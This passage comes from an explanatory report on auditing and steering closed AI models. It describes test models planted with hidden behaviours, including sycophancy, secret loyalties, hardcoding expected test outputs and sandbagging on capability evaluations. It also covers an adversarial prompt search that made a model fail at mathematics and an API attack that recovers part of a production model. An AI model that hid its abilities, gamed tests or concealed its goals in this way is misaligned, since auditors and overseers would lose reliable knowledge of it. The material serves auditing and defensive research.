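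The best black-box result also depends heavily on how the model was trained. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. It averaged only about 31% on the other two, given an overall rate of 58.0% and four groups of equal size. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when given a passage to continue, and nobody knows whether a fault that arose by accident would surface so easily. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

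Ten guesses is also generous. All 56 models have something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a problem in a harmless model.

### Why agents waste good evidence

Some tools produced useful evidence but did little to help the agent. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

Agents often leave a good tool unused or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried text completion. When agents had prefilling, they often supplied opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The helper models solved much of this problem by producing varied inputs automatically.

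A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries. Agents with the summaries caught a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but caught a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty had a worse effect, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agents followed these false leads.

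The last difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed a strong clue, features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

This means *AuditBench* measures a tool and its user together. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from October 2025, and a stronger one might do better with the same evidence. The researchers expect that helpers may matter less as agents improve. The white-box tools' low scores are therefore weak evidence against white-box access itself.

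### What a customer can still do through an API

*AuditBench* counts prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box because they don't require access to the model's internals. They do require an interface that accepts unusual inputs. Claude Fable 5.1 and its successors do not allow prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. This restriction applies even to the vetted organisations that can use Mythos 5.2. User sampling and text completion require even more control over the interface, because the auditor has to set the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak.

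For an outsider who can only hold conversations, the right baseline for white-box tools is therefore the 35.5% success rate of ordinary conversation, not 58.0%. Deeper access looks more useful against that baseline. *AuditBench* did not test a helper model that generates ordinary conversations in bulk, and such a model might narrow the difference. Owners could also help auditors a good deal without revealing weights, by letting them use input formats that ordinary customers can't.

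### Training a model to describe its own faults

A newer white-box method has caught up with the best black-box tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) created several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each version describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to an unfamiliar version of the model and ask what is unusual about it.

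On the *AuditBench* models, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the older white-box tools. The adapter's lead is small, however, since *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved the training of such adapters by averaging the weights of pairs of training models. This created new models that show both behaviours, which gave the adapter more examples to learn from. The rate at which *AuditBench* models correctly described their hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points as a result.

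Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on a copy of the model from the 2025 experiment with four teams. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 planted habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never revealed the objective that connected them, so a person would still have had to work that out.

The method works best on behaviour that a model acquired after the version the researchers trained the adapter on. In a test of two behaviours, the model described them correctly 22% and 26% of the time when they were new, but 8% and 10% of the time when the starting model already had them. An auditor who suspects that a fault dates from a model's original training would therefore get less help. In either case, the auditor would need permission to attach new weights to the owner's model.

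All these scores also depend on how closely the test models resemble real ones. *AuditBench* warns that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. Crude training can also make an audit harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 test models from earlier research that follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training these models to answer only "yes" or "no" had damaged their ability to converse, so a model asked to explain a decision might give no reason.

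Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently with the same rules. The logit lens became more useful on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, it also revealed more about models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). A white-box tool can therefore look weak because the test model's general abilities are impaired.

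### Models that hide what they can do

An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack has to measure the model's best performance. Sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, would make a dangerous model look safe. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a contest to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025).

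A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which of five tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science, a hacking exercise and noughts and crosses. To win, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each harmless one.

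In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of working time to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models and was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. One of the harmless models was a padded copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference, and the team thought this copy was 95% likely to be sandbagging.

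Prompting misled the team because an odd prompt could raise a harmless model's score as much as a sandbagging model's. The probes did better, giving high deception scores on many tests to the sandbagging model that the team cleared. But the double negatives also produced high scores in other models, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Auditors in *AuditBench* also failed to use helpful evidence from inside the model.

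The second phase allowed another 80 hours and some fine-tuning. The team trained four of the five models, each on a single correct answer to a test question, and measured how much their scores rose. It had no time to train the fifth, the padded copy. The sandbagging model that the team had cleared improved so much that the team raised its estimate of sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also dropped its suspicion of one harmless model. But it became less sure about the other sandbagging model, which it had judged correctly before, and ended with two correct verdicts out of five, when coin tosses would average two and a half.

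The team also ran out of time to try this training on the hacking exercise, the only test on which the second sandbagging model held back. When the researchers tried it afterwards, that model's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on a single example was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models on the tests where they held back. But it also raised some harmless models' scores, including one by 10 points on the science test, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

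This may matter less to a regulator than it seems. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous the model could be needs the score after training, whatever the reason for the lower score before it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training in the short term, though they warn that their test models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without being made to. The contest had only five models and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable detection rates.

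The introspection adapter later gave another sign of sandbagging. With it attached, the two sandbagging models described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar *AuditBench* models that were not sandbagging. The adapter did not reveal what the models were holding back. An auditor could reasonably treat the higher rate as a reason to try fine-tuning, but not as proof of sandbagging.

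### Matching the access to the fault

Black-box access is enough for faults that show up in ordinary answers. In *AuditBench*, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through conversation alone. An auditor can likewise catch the charity's out-of-date income limit by comparing the assistant's answers with the official figure. White-box access would add little, though the training data might show which old pages the figure came from.

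To find behaviour that appears only with certain people or subjects, an auditor needs a clue about where to look. One *AuditBench* model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped to expose this. User sampling with a helper exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. Another model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one version of it, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 by bringing up features related to the subject. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 15. In both cases, control over the input format helped at least as much as access to the model's internals.

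Sometimes an auditor can learn more from the training data than from the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits of models with a secret political loyalty turned up nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured, but a check of the training data identified suspicious examples.

The clearest case for deeper access is the search for hidden abilities, since one round of fine-tuning revealed abilities that had not been found through weeks of prompting. An auditor could use this method without a copy of the weights if the owner ran the fine-tuning.

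Auditors need outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and internal documents, to determine what caused a fault and who is responsible. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful content and child sexual abuse material others had overlooked. The owner's test results and internal documents can also show whether it knew about a fault before release and what it did next, which auditors can't learn from the model's answers or weights.

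## Steering with prompts and trained advisor models

A customer who finds a fault in a closed model can often get better answers by changing its prompt. The simplest way is to write a better instruction. The customer can also use software to search for one, or train a small model to write advice for each question. These methods work only as far as the owner has trained the model to follow customers' instructions.

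### How much steering the owner permits

OpenAI sets out its limits in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (customers who build on its models) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

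OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule in the Spec and every instruction has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself | No customer or user |
| System | OpenAI | No customer or user |
| Developer | The customer's system prompt | OpenAI, through the two levels above |
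| User | The user's messages, and defaults in the Spec such as truthfulness | The customer; the user can also override the defaults, but only explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec such as tone | The customer or the user, even by implication |

The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard safety rule outranks the request. It should normally agree to make fun of a user who asks for that, because the Spec's policy against abuse is only a default.

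The owner can also change which principles a prompt can override. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the October version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level, where explicit instructions can override it.

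Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to trust Anthropic most, then business customers, then users, though this order is not strict. A customer may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but may not make Claude work against them. A model that relies on judgement can handle situations that no rule covers, but customers will find it harder to predict from the document alone whether an unusual instruction will work.

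Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind revisions to the Spec or teach something OpenAI didn't intend, and it can't cover every situation. Customers therefore have to test whether their instructions work.

### Searching for a better prompt

Most people improve a prompt by reading a few bad answers, guessing what went wrong and changing the wording. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this process. The customer supplies a starting prompt, example tasks and a way to score the answers.

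GEPA runs the prompt on a few of the examples and records what the model did. The scoring program returns a score for each answer and, where possible, an explanation in words, such as the error message from failed code. A language model then reads the prompt, the records and the feedback, identifies which instructions caused the problems, and rewrites them. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same examples. If the score rises, GEPA adds the new prompt to a pool of candidates and scores it on a separate set of examples. GEPA repeats this cycle until the budget runs out, then gives the customer the prompt with the best average score on the separate set.

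A search that always rewrites the current best prompt tends to get stuck on one idea. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one example, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It picks the next prompt to rewrite at random from these, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always rewriting the best prompt.

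One of the test systems answers questions that require information from two documents. The starting prompt for its second search was a one-line instruction to produce a query. The final prompt included the query's purpose and instructions for writing it. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GPT-4.1 mini's score on this task rose from 38% to 69%, and its average across six tasks rose from 53.03 to 65.22.

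Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with training a model's weights, which they could do only on an open model, Qwen3 8B. From a baseline of 45.23, training raised the average score to 48.91 and GEPA raised it to 54.85, though training did better on competition mathematics (38% against 32%). GEPA ran the system between 1,839 and 7,051 times per task, compared with 24,000 for training. So a customer without access to the weights does not always lose much by working on the prompt instead.

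The same search can also find prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the scoring to look for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and the sleep of dolphins. It cut the model's success rate from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most of its responses with the placeholder for the final answer instead of the answer. A customer who adds a stray sentence to a working prompt would be wise to test the prompt again.

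### Training a model to give advice

GEPA produces a single prompt for all questions. A question about a pensioner's tax return and one about a student's may need different guidance, and a prompt that covers every case can grow very long.

Researchers had already trained small models to write or rewrite prompts for larger ones. In Directional Stimulus Prompting (2023), a small model supplied hints, such as keywords to include in a summary. Black-Box Prompt Optimization, or BPO (2024), trained a model to rewrite users' requests so that the answers would match people's preferences. Matryoshka Pilot (2025) broke a long task into smaller ones and guided the larger model through them. All three needed examples of good hints or rewrites from an expert, which could be a stronger model.

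*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) removed that requirement. Its method, Advisor Models, trains a small open model, such as one from the Qwen family, to advise the closed model. The advisor reads the question and writes a short piece of advice, which the customer's software adds to the closed model's prompt. A program scores the closed model's answer, and reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the advisor's weights. The closed model's weights stay the same, and the customer needs nothing from its owner except the answers.

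The reinforcement learning method is called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, the advisor writes several pieces of advice, and each leads to an answer with its own score. GRPO compares each score with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the score of the closed model's answer after advice i. Training makes advice with a positive Aᵢ more likely and advice with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Suppose the advisor writes eight pieces of advice about one tax question, and the closed model answers correctly after six of them. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Aᵢ is then 0.58 for each of the six successful pieces and −1.73 for each of the two failures. If all eight answers were right, or all eight wrong, every Aᵢ would be zero and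 the advisor would learn nothing from that question.

In a review-writing test, each imaginary user had a preferred length that the advisor wasn't told. For a user who wanted ten words, the advisor at the start of training made up a preference for detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. By the end of training, it recommended eight to ten.

### What advisors achieved

Asawa and colleagues trained each advisor with a cheap closed model to save money, then tried that advisor on a leading model from the same company.

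| Task | Cheap model, alone → with trained advisor | Leading model, alone → with trained advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tax questions (correct answers) | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% → 85.6% |
| Software repairs (steps per task; fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |
| Translation from Kalamang (similarity to a reference translation) | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |

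The tax result is the most striking, but it is based on only 25 test questions, all from the easiest level of the benchmark. The improvement is between four and five more correct answers.

The software tasks were 49 repairs to a single Python library, and the advisor gave new advice after every five steps. It reduced the number of steps the models took without reducing the share of problems they solved. The research summary reports a 24.6% reduction for Gemini 3 Pro, but the drop from 31.7 to 26.3 steps is 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

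Kalamang is a language with very little text for training models. The advisor helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but most of its advice was redundant for GPT-5. GPT-5 also had less room to improve, since human experts score 51.6 on the Kalamang test. Training an advisor made no significant difference on 500 mathematics problems that GPT-4o mini already handled well.

Advice can also make a model perform worse. On the tax questions, the closed model first answered alone, then read the advisor's comments and revised its answer. With an untrained advisor, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0%, because poor comments led it to abandon correct answers. An untrained advisor also made Gemini 2.5 Flash quicker at software repairs, but cut the share it solved from 61.2% to 52.6%. A customer who adds an advisor model without training or testing it could easily make the service worse.

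GEPA did poorly in these comparisons. It scored 58.4% on the tax questions, which beat the untrained advisor but not GPT-4.1 mini alone, and it made no difference to translation. Two of the six people behind Advisor Models also worked on GEPA, and the team checked its GEPA setup for the personalisation tests with GEPA's developers, so the poor results are not due to researchers running a rival's method badly. However, the tasks suited an advisor because they depended on specialised knowledge or on preferences that differed between users, so these results don't contradict GEPA's good results elsewhere.

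Asawa and colleagues also compared training an advisor with training the model itself. On a translation task, training an open model directly raised its score from 31.17 to 42.38, while training an advisor for it raised the score to 38.98, about 70% of the gain. That is a good result for a customer who cannot change the model's weights, though it comes from one task and one pair of small models.

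### What training costs

Every piece of advice needs an answer from the closed model before anyone can score it. With 200 training examples, 20 passes through them (called epochs) and eight pieces of advice per example, the number of calls is:

200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000

Asawa and colleagues estimated that this many calls to a leading model would cost thousands of dollars. At ten cents a call, the bill would be $3,200. Training with a cheap model and then switching to the expensive one cuts this cost by orders of magnitude. The switch works because the advice is in ordinary language, which any capable model can read. The advisor trained on translation with GPT-4o mini also raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, another company's model, from 40.2 to 45.1.

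Training and running the advisor add to the cost of calling the closed model. The researchers trained most of their advisors on a machine with eight H100 chips, which few small organisations own, though they can rent one. The advisor also has to run every time a user asks a question. The version that comments on a first attempt needs two answers from the closed model each time, which roughly doubles the cost of those calls.

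Letting the closed model control when it calls the advisor could save money, but in practice the leading models rarely called it, and the customer could not train them to do so more often.

### Advice that the closed model can follow

The failures of untrained advisors suggest that sensible advice is not enough if the closed model can't use it. In *ExecTune*, Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's cloud division built a theory and a training method around this idea. They call the advisor a guide, the closed model a core and the advice a strategy.

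The theory starts by treating the advisor and the closed model as one system. The probability that the system gives answer a to question s is:

π_gc(a | s) = Σ_z π_g(z | s) × π_c(a | s, z)

Here π_g(z | s) is the probability that the advisor writes strategy z, and π_c(a | s, z) is the probability that the closed model gives answer a after reading it. The sum runs over every strategy the advisor might write. The customer can change only π_g.

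Let q(s, z) be the probability that the closed model carries out strategy z successfully. The executability of the advisor's strategies for question s is the average of these probabilities:

α(s) = Σ_z π_g(z | s) × q(s, z)

Suppose the advisor writes a simple strategy 60% of the time, and the closed model carries it out successfully in 90% of attempts. The other 40% of the time, the advisor writes a cleverer strategy, which the closed model carries out successfully in only 50% of attempts. The executability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the advisor always wrote the simple strategy, it would rise to 0.90.

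Lingam and colleagues then prove a limit on how far the pair can fall behind a large, expensive model:

V_L − V_gc ≤ 2 × H × R_max × E[1 − α(s)]

V_L is the large model's expected total reward, and V_gc is the pair's. H is the number of steps in the task, R_max is the highest reward for one step, and E is an average over the situations that the large model would encounter. The gap between the two expected rewards is at most a constant times the average rate at which strategies fail. The proof assumes that whenever the closed model carries out a strategy successfully, it behaves just as the large model would.

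The limit is loose. For a single answer worth one point, an executability of 0.74 gives a maximum gap of 2 × 0.26 = 0.52, but the assumption alone implies a gap of at most 0.26, since the pair matches the large model 74% of the time. The theory is therefore more useful for guiding training than for forecasting scores. It gives the customer a reason to prefer a plain strategy that the closed model can follow over a brilliant one that it can't.

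The training has two stages. In the first, a strong model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the mathematics experiment) writes a strategy for a problem, and the closed model tries to solve the problem with that strategy. If the closed model fails, the strong model revises the strategy and the closed model tries again. The advisor then learns to imitate the strategies that worked.

The second stage is GRPO with a more elaborate score:

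score = S × (R + β + γJ − κD)

S is 1 if the advisor wrote its strategy in the required format and 0 if not, so a badly formatted strategy gets no reward even when the answer is right. R is the reward for the closed model's answer, and β is a small bonus for the correct format. J is another model's rating of the strategy, which drops to zero if the strategy reveals the final answer. D measures how much worse the closed model did with the strategy than without it, and is zero if the strategy did no harm. The constants γ and κ set the weights of J and D. The penalty for harm targets the kind of failure that lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on the tax questions by almost 13 points.

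Lingam and colleagues tested the method on grade-school math problems, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the closed model and the very small Qwen3-1.7B as the advisor.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku alone | 70.89% |
| With three similar worked examples in the prompt | 75.97% |
| With an untrained advisor | 73.46% |
| With an advisor after the first stage only | 81.05% |
| With an advisor trained by the Advisor Models method | 84.61% |
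| With an advisor trained by ExecTune | 93.56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, alone | 90.90% |

Part of this gain may come from the advisor's own ability. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 73.39% of the problems by itself, slightly more than the model it was advising. The advisor is not allowed to give away the answer, but its strategy can still contain most of the work needed to reach it. The experiment is also weaker evidence about current models, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and today's leading models solve such problems easily. It supports the claim that a customer can make a cheap model perform like a more expensive one, but not the claim that ExecTune would improve the best models.

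The results on programming are similar. On a benchmark not used for training, Claude 3 Haiku passed 73.17% of the tests alone and 91.46% with an ExecTune advisor. Adding worked examples to its prompt instead lowered the score to 68.67%, probably because they came from the training benchmark and were too specific to it. All of these tasks required one strategy and one answer. Lingam and colleagues did not test long tasks, in which the advisor would have to change its strategy after a mistake.

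### When a plain instruction is enough

The charity can add the new income limit and its effective date to its system prompt, where they should take precedence over a user's claim that the limit is lower. Because this information fits in one sentence, the charity has little reason to train an advisor to supply it. If the assistant also makes reasoning errors, such as adding up a household's income wrongly, the charity could run GEPA on a set of questions with official answers.

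An advisor is more useful when the guidance differs from case to case and is too long or too subtle to write down. In a larger version of the review-writing test, with 100 users, GPT-4o mini's average reward was 0.62 out of 1. Putting all 100 preferences in its prompt raised this only to 0.63, while a trained advisor raised it to 0.85.

### Where steering fails

A prompt or advisor that works well with one version of a model may work less well with the next. Switching models is often unavoidable. For example, GPT-5, the model used in the translation test, is due to be shut down. An owner may also change a model without telling anyone. Much of the benefit can carry over to a new model. Agrawal and colleagues developed prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, which kept about three-quarters of the gain from developing prompts on GPT-4.1 mini itself. But the loss was uneven,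 and most of the gain disappeared on one set of mathematics problems.

Newer models can also make old instructions unnecessary. OpenAI used to tell its models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, and its current models do this without being told. The customer's best protection is to keep the test questions and rerun them, with and without the steering, whenever the model changes.

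No prompt has the authority to override the owner's hard rules. A firm that traces people might want a model to piece together a stranger's home address, but OpenAI's current Model Spec puts particular emphasis on protecting private personal information at root level. Better wording would not entitle the firm to an answer, and an advisor's text has no more authority than the prompt that contains it. If some wording did get past the rule, the firm would be relying on a fault that OpenAI could fix at any time. A customer can still use a corrector (a program that edits finished answers), but that doesn't help if the answer is a refusal.

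Automatic steering also needs a way to score answers. Tax questions have correct answers, software has tests, and translations have reference versions. No such check exists for advice on whether a frightened tenant should confront her landlord or wait, and the result of either choice may not be clear for months. GEPA can make some use of written comments from human graders, but the graders would have to read and rate many answers.

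The usual substitute is another model acting as a judge. Asawa and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to decide whether a review matched a user's reading level, a fairly simple judgement. On harder questions, the advisor learns whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. If the judge gives confident answers higher scores, training will favour advice that makes the closed model sound confident, and the scores will rise even if the tenant gets no better help.

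## Steering with token probabilities, hosted fine-tuning and hosted internals

Prompts and advisor models change the text that goes into a closed model. Other methods act on the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, on its weights or on its activations. A customer can use these methods only if the owner returns the scores, runs the training or lets customers send instructions that act on the activations.

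### Adding a small model's training to a large one

Proxy-tuning gives a large model some of the effect of fine-tuning without touching its weights. In the version that Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, describe, the customer takes a small open model and fine-tunes a copy of it. For every token of an answer, the customer's software runs the large model, the tuned small model and the untuned small model on the same text. It then adds the difference between the two small models to the large model's logits:

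p = softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned)

Suppose a museum that used to close at five now closes at six. Its assistant has written "The museum closes at", and there are three possible next tokens. The museum has trained the small model on its recent notices.

| Next token | Large model | Small model, untuned → tuned | Difference | New logit | Probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
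| five | 2 | 2 → 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 → 0.21 |
| six | 1 | 0 → 1 | +1 | 2 | 0.24 → 0.58 |
| seven | 0 | 0 → 1 | +1 | 1 | 0.09 → 0.21 |

The tuned small model gives all three tokens the same score, so on its own it would pick one at random. Tuning only made "five" less likely. The large model already scored "six" above "seven", and the sum keeps that order, so the combination picks "six", which neither model alone scored above both other tokens.

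The customer can also multiply the difference by a constant to make the steering stronger or weaker. When Liu and colleagues did this on a test of misleading questions, stronger steering made the answers steadily more truthful. But the answers were most informative at a constant of 0.4, possibly because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

### What proxy-tuning achieved in 2024

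Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now old. They used 7-billion-parameter versions to steer the 70-billion-parameter version, and compared the result with a 70-billion-parameter model that had received the training directly. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Large model, untuned | Large model, proxy-tuned | Large model, tuned directly | Small model, tuned |
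|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (wins against a reference) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| School mathematics, after general chat training | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| Toxic answers (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions (truthful and informative) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| Trivia, after training on trivia | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 55.8 |
| Data science code, after training on code | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 53.6 |

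According to the research summary, proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models on tests of general chat training, but results varied widely. In mathematics, it closed only about half of the gap. On data science code, the proxy-tuned large model did worse than the small tuned model alone, so a customer would have done better without the large model.

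Customers should also expect smaller gains than those measured on the untuned Llama 2 models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models that companies sell through an API have already been trained to follow instructions.

One experiment used proxy-tuning to update the knowledge of GPT-3.5, a closed model whose training data ended in September 2021. The researchers asked it 3,531 multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. To make the tuned small model, they searched for ten articles on each question and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Proxy-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain is small given that the small model was trained on articles chosen to match the test, and a customer with those articles could simply have put them in the prompt.

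The questions had to be multiple-choice because OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which was usually enough to cover the letters A to D. The API also couldn't continue a half-written answer, so the researchers could steer only one token.

### Better training and mismatched vocabularies

Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the small model alone and combines its logits with the large model's only when answering questions. Consistent Proxy Tuning (*CPT*; He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also combines them during training. For each training example, it calculates the combined logits and adjusts the small model to bring them closer to the right answer. The small model therefore learns to correct the large model's mistakes instead of learning the whole task.

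He and colleagues tested this on six language tasks, with Llama 2 7B steering Llama 2 13B. The untuned large model averaged 54.89%. Ordinary proxy-tuning raised this to 70.58%, but the tuned small model scored 70.62% by itself, so combining it with the large model did not improve the average. CPT reached 72.99%, and direct training of the large model reached 76.49%. But CPT requires an outside customer to have the large model's scores for every training example as well as for every answer.

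Adding logits token by token also requires the models to share a vocabulary, the list of tokens they can write. One model may treat "hypothesis" as a single token while another splits it into two. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. A byte is the unit computers use to store text, and an English letter takes up one. If the text so far ends in "hypot", the method finds every valid way the model's tokens could cover those letters, including with tokens that run past them. It groups these by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every model then scores the same 256 possible bytes, so the software can add and subtract the scores as before.

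Hayase and colleagues used this method to steer Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from a different developer. On school mathematics, the combination scored 76.6%, against 55.3% for Llama and 51.9% for the tuned OLMo model. On a general knowledge test, it scored 59.5%, against 27.8% for Llama and 35.2% for the tuned OLMo model. On open-ended instructions, it only equalled the tuned OLMo model, at 33.5%.

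These results are stronger than the 2024 results on code, and they show that a customer doesn't need a small model related to the large one. But all the models were open. The byte-level method still needs the large model's probabilities across its vocabulary, often for several ways of splitting the same text, so it requires at least as much API access as the original method.

### What token scores reveal about a model

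Owners have a reason to withhold these scores. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of activations, called the hidden state, by a table of weights to get a logit for every token. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary, which leaves a pattern in the logits.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state that is a single number, which it multiplies by 2, 1 and −1 to get the three logits. Every set of logits would be a multiple of (2, 1, −1), such as (4, 2, −2) or (6, 3, −3), and an outsider who saw a few sets could work out that all three logits came from one number. Likewise, the open model Pythia 1.4B has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so after about 2,048 sets of logits from different prompts, each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Counting the sets needed before this happens gives the size of the hidden state, which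 is a clue to the size of the model.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. They knew of no commercial API that returned logits for the whole vocabulary, so they reconstructed the logits from two common API features. One returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often.

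By adding a large bias B to four tokens, an outsider could push them into the top five beside the token that was already the most likely. If yᵢ is the log-probability returned for a boosted token and y_R is the one for the original favourite, the difference between their true logits is:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If B is 20 and the boosted token's returned log-probability is 3 higher than the favourite's, its true logit is 17 lower than the favourite's. Each request gives four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests for one prompt.

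Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from a mathematical transformation that they couldn't determine. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state. OpenAI confirmed the size and asked them not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the size at about 4,096. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed the lower number because developers usually choose powers of two.

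Neither team came close to copying a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and knew of no immediate practical harm from learning it. They worried more that someone might extend the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that owners should keep the features, because customers could use them to hold owners to account. The pattern in a model's logits works as a signature. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the owner has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If both change, the owner has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. An auditor would learn more from this than from the tests that only detect a change. They also pointed out that knowing the size of the hidden state would not help a competitor improve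 its own model.

The attack never made proxy-tuning practical on closed models. At 25,000 requests per token, a 200-token answer would take 5 million requests. Finlayson and colleagues found a way to use the signature to cut this to about 800 requests per token, but the same answer would still take 160,000 requests.

### Token probabilities in late 2026

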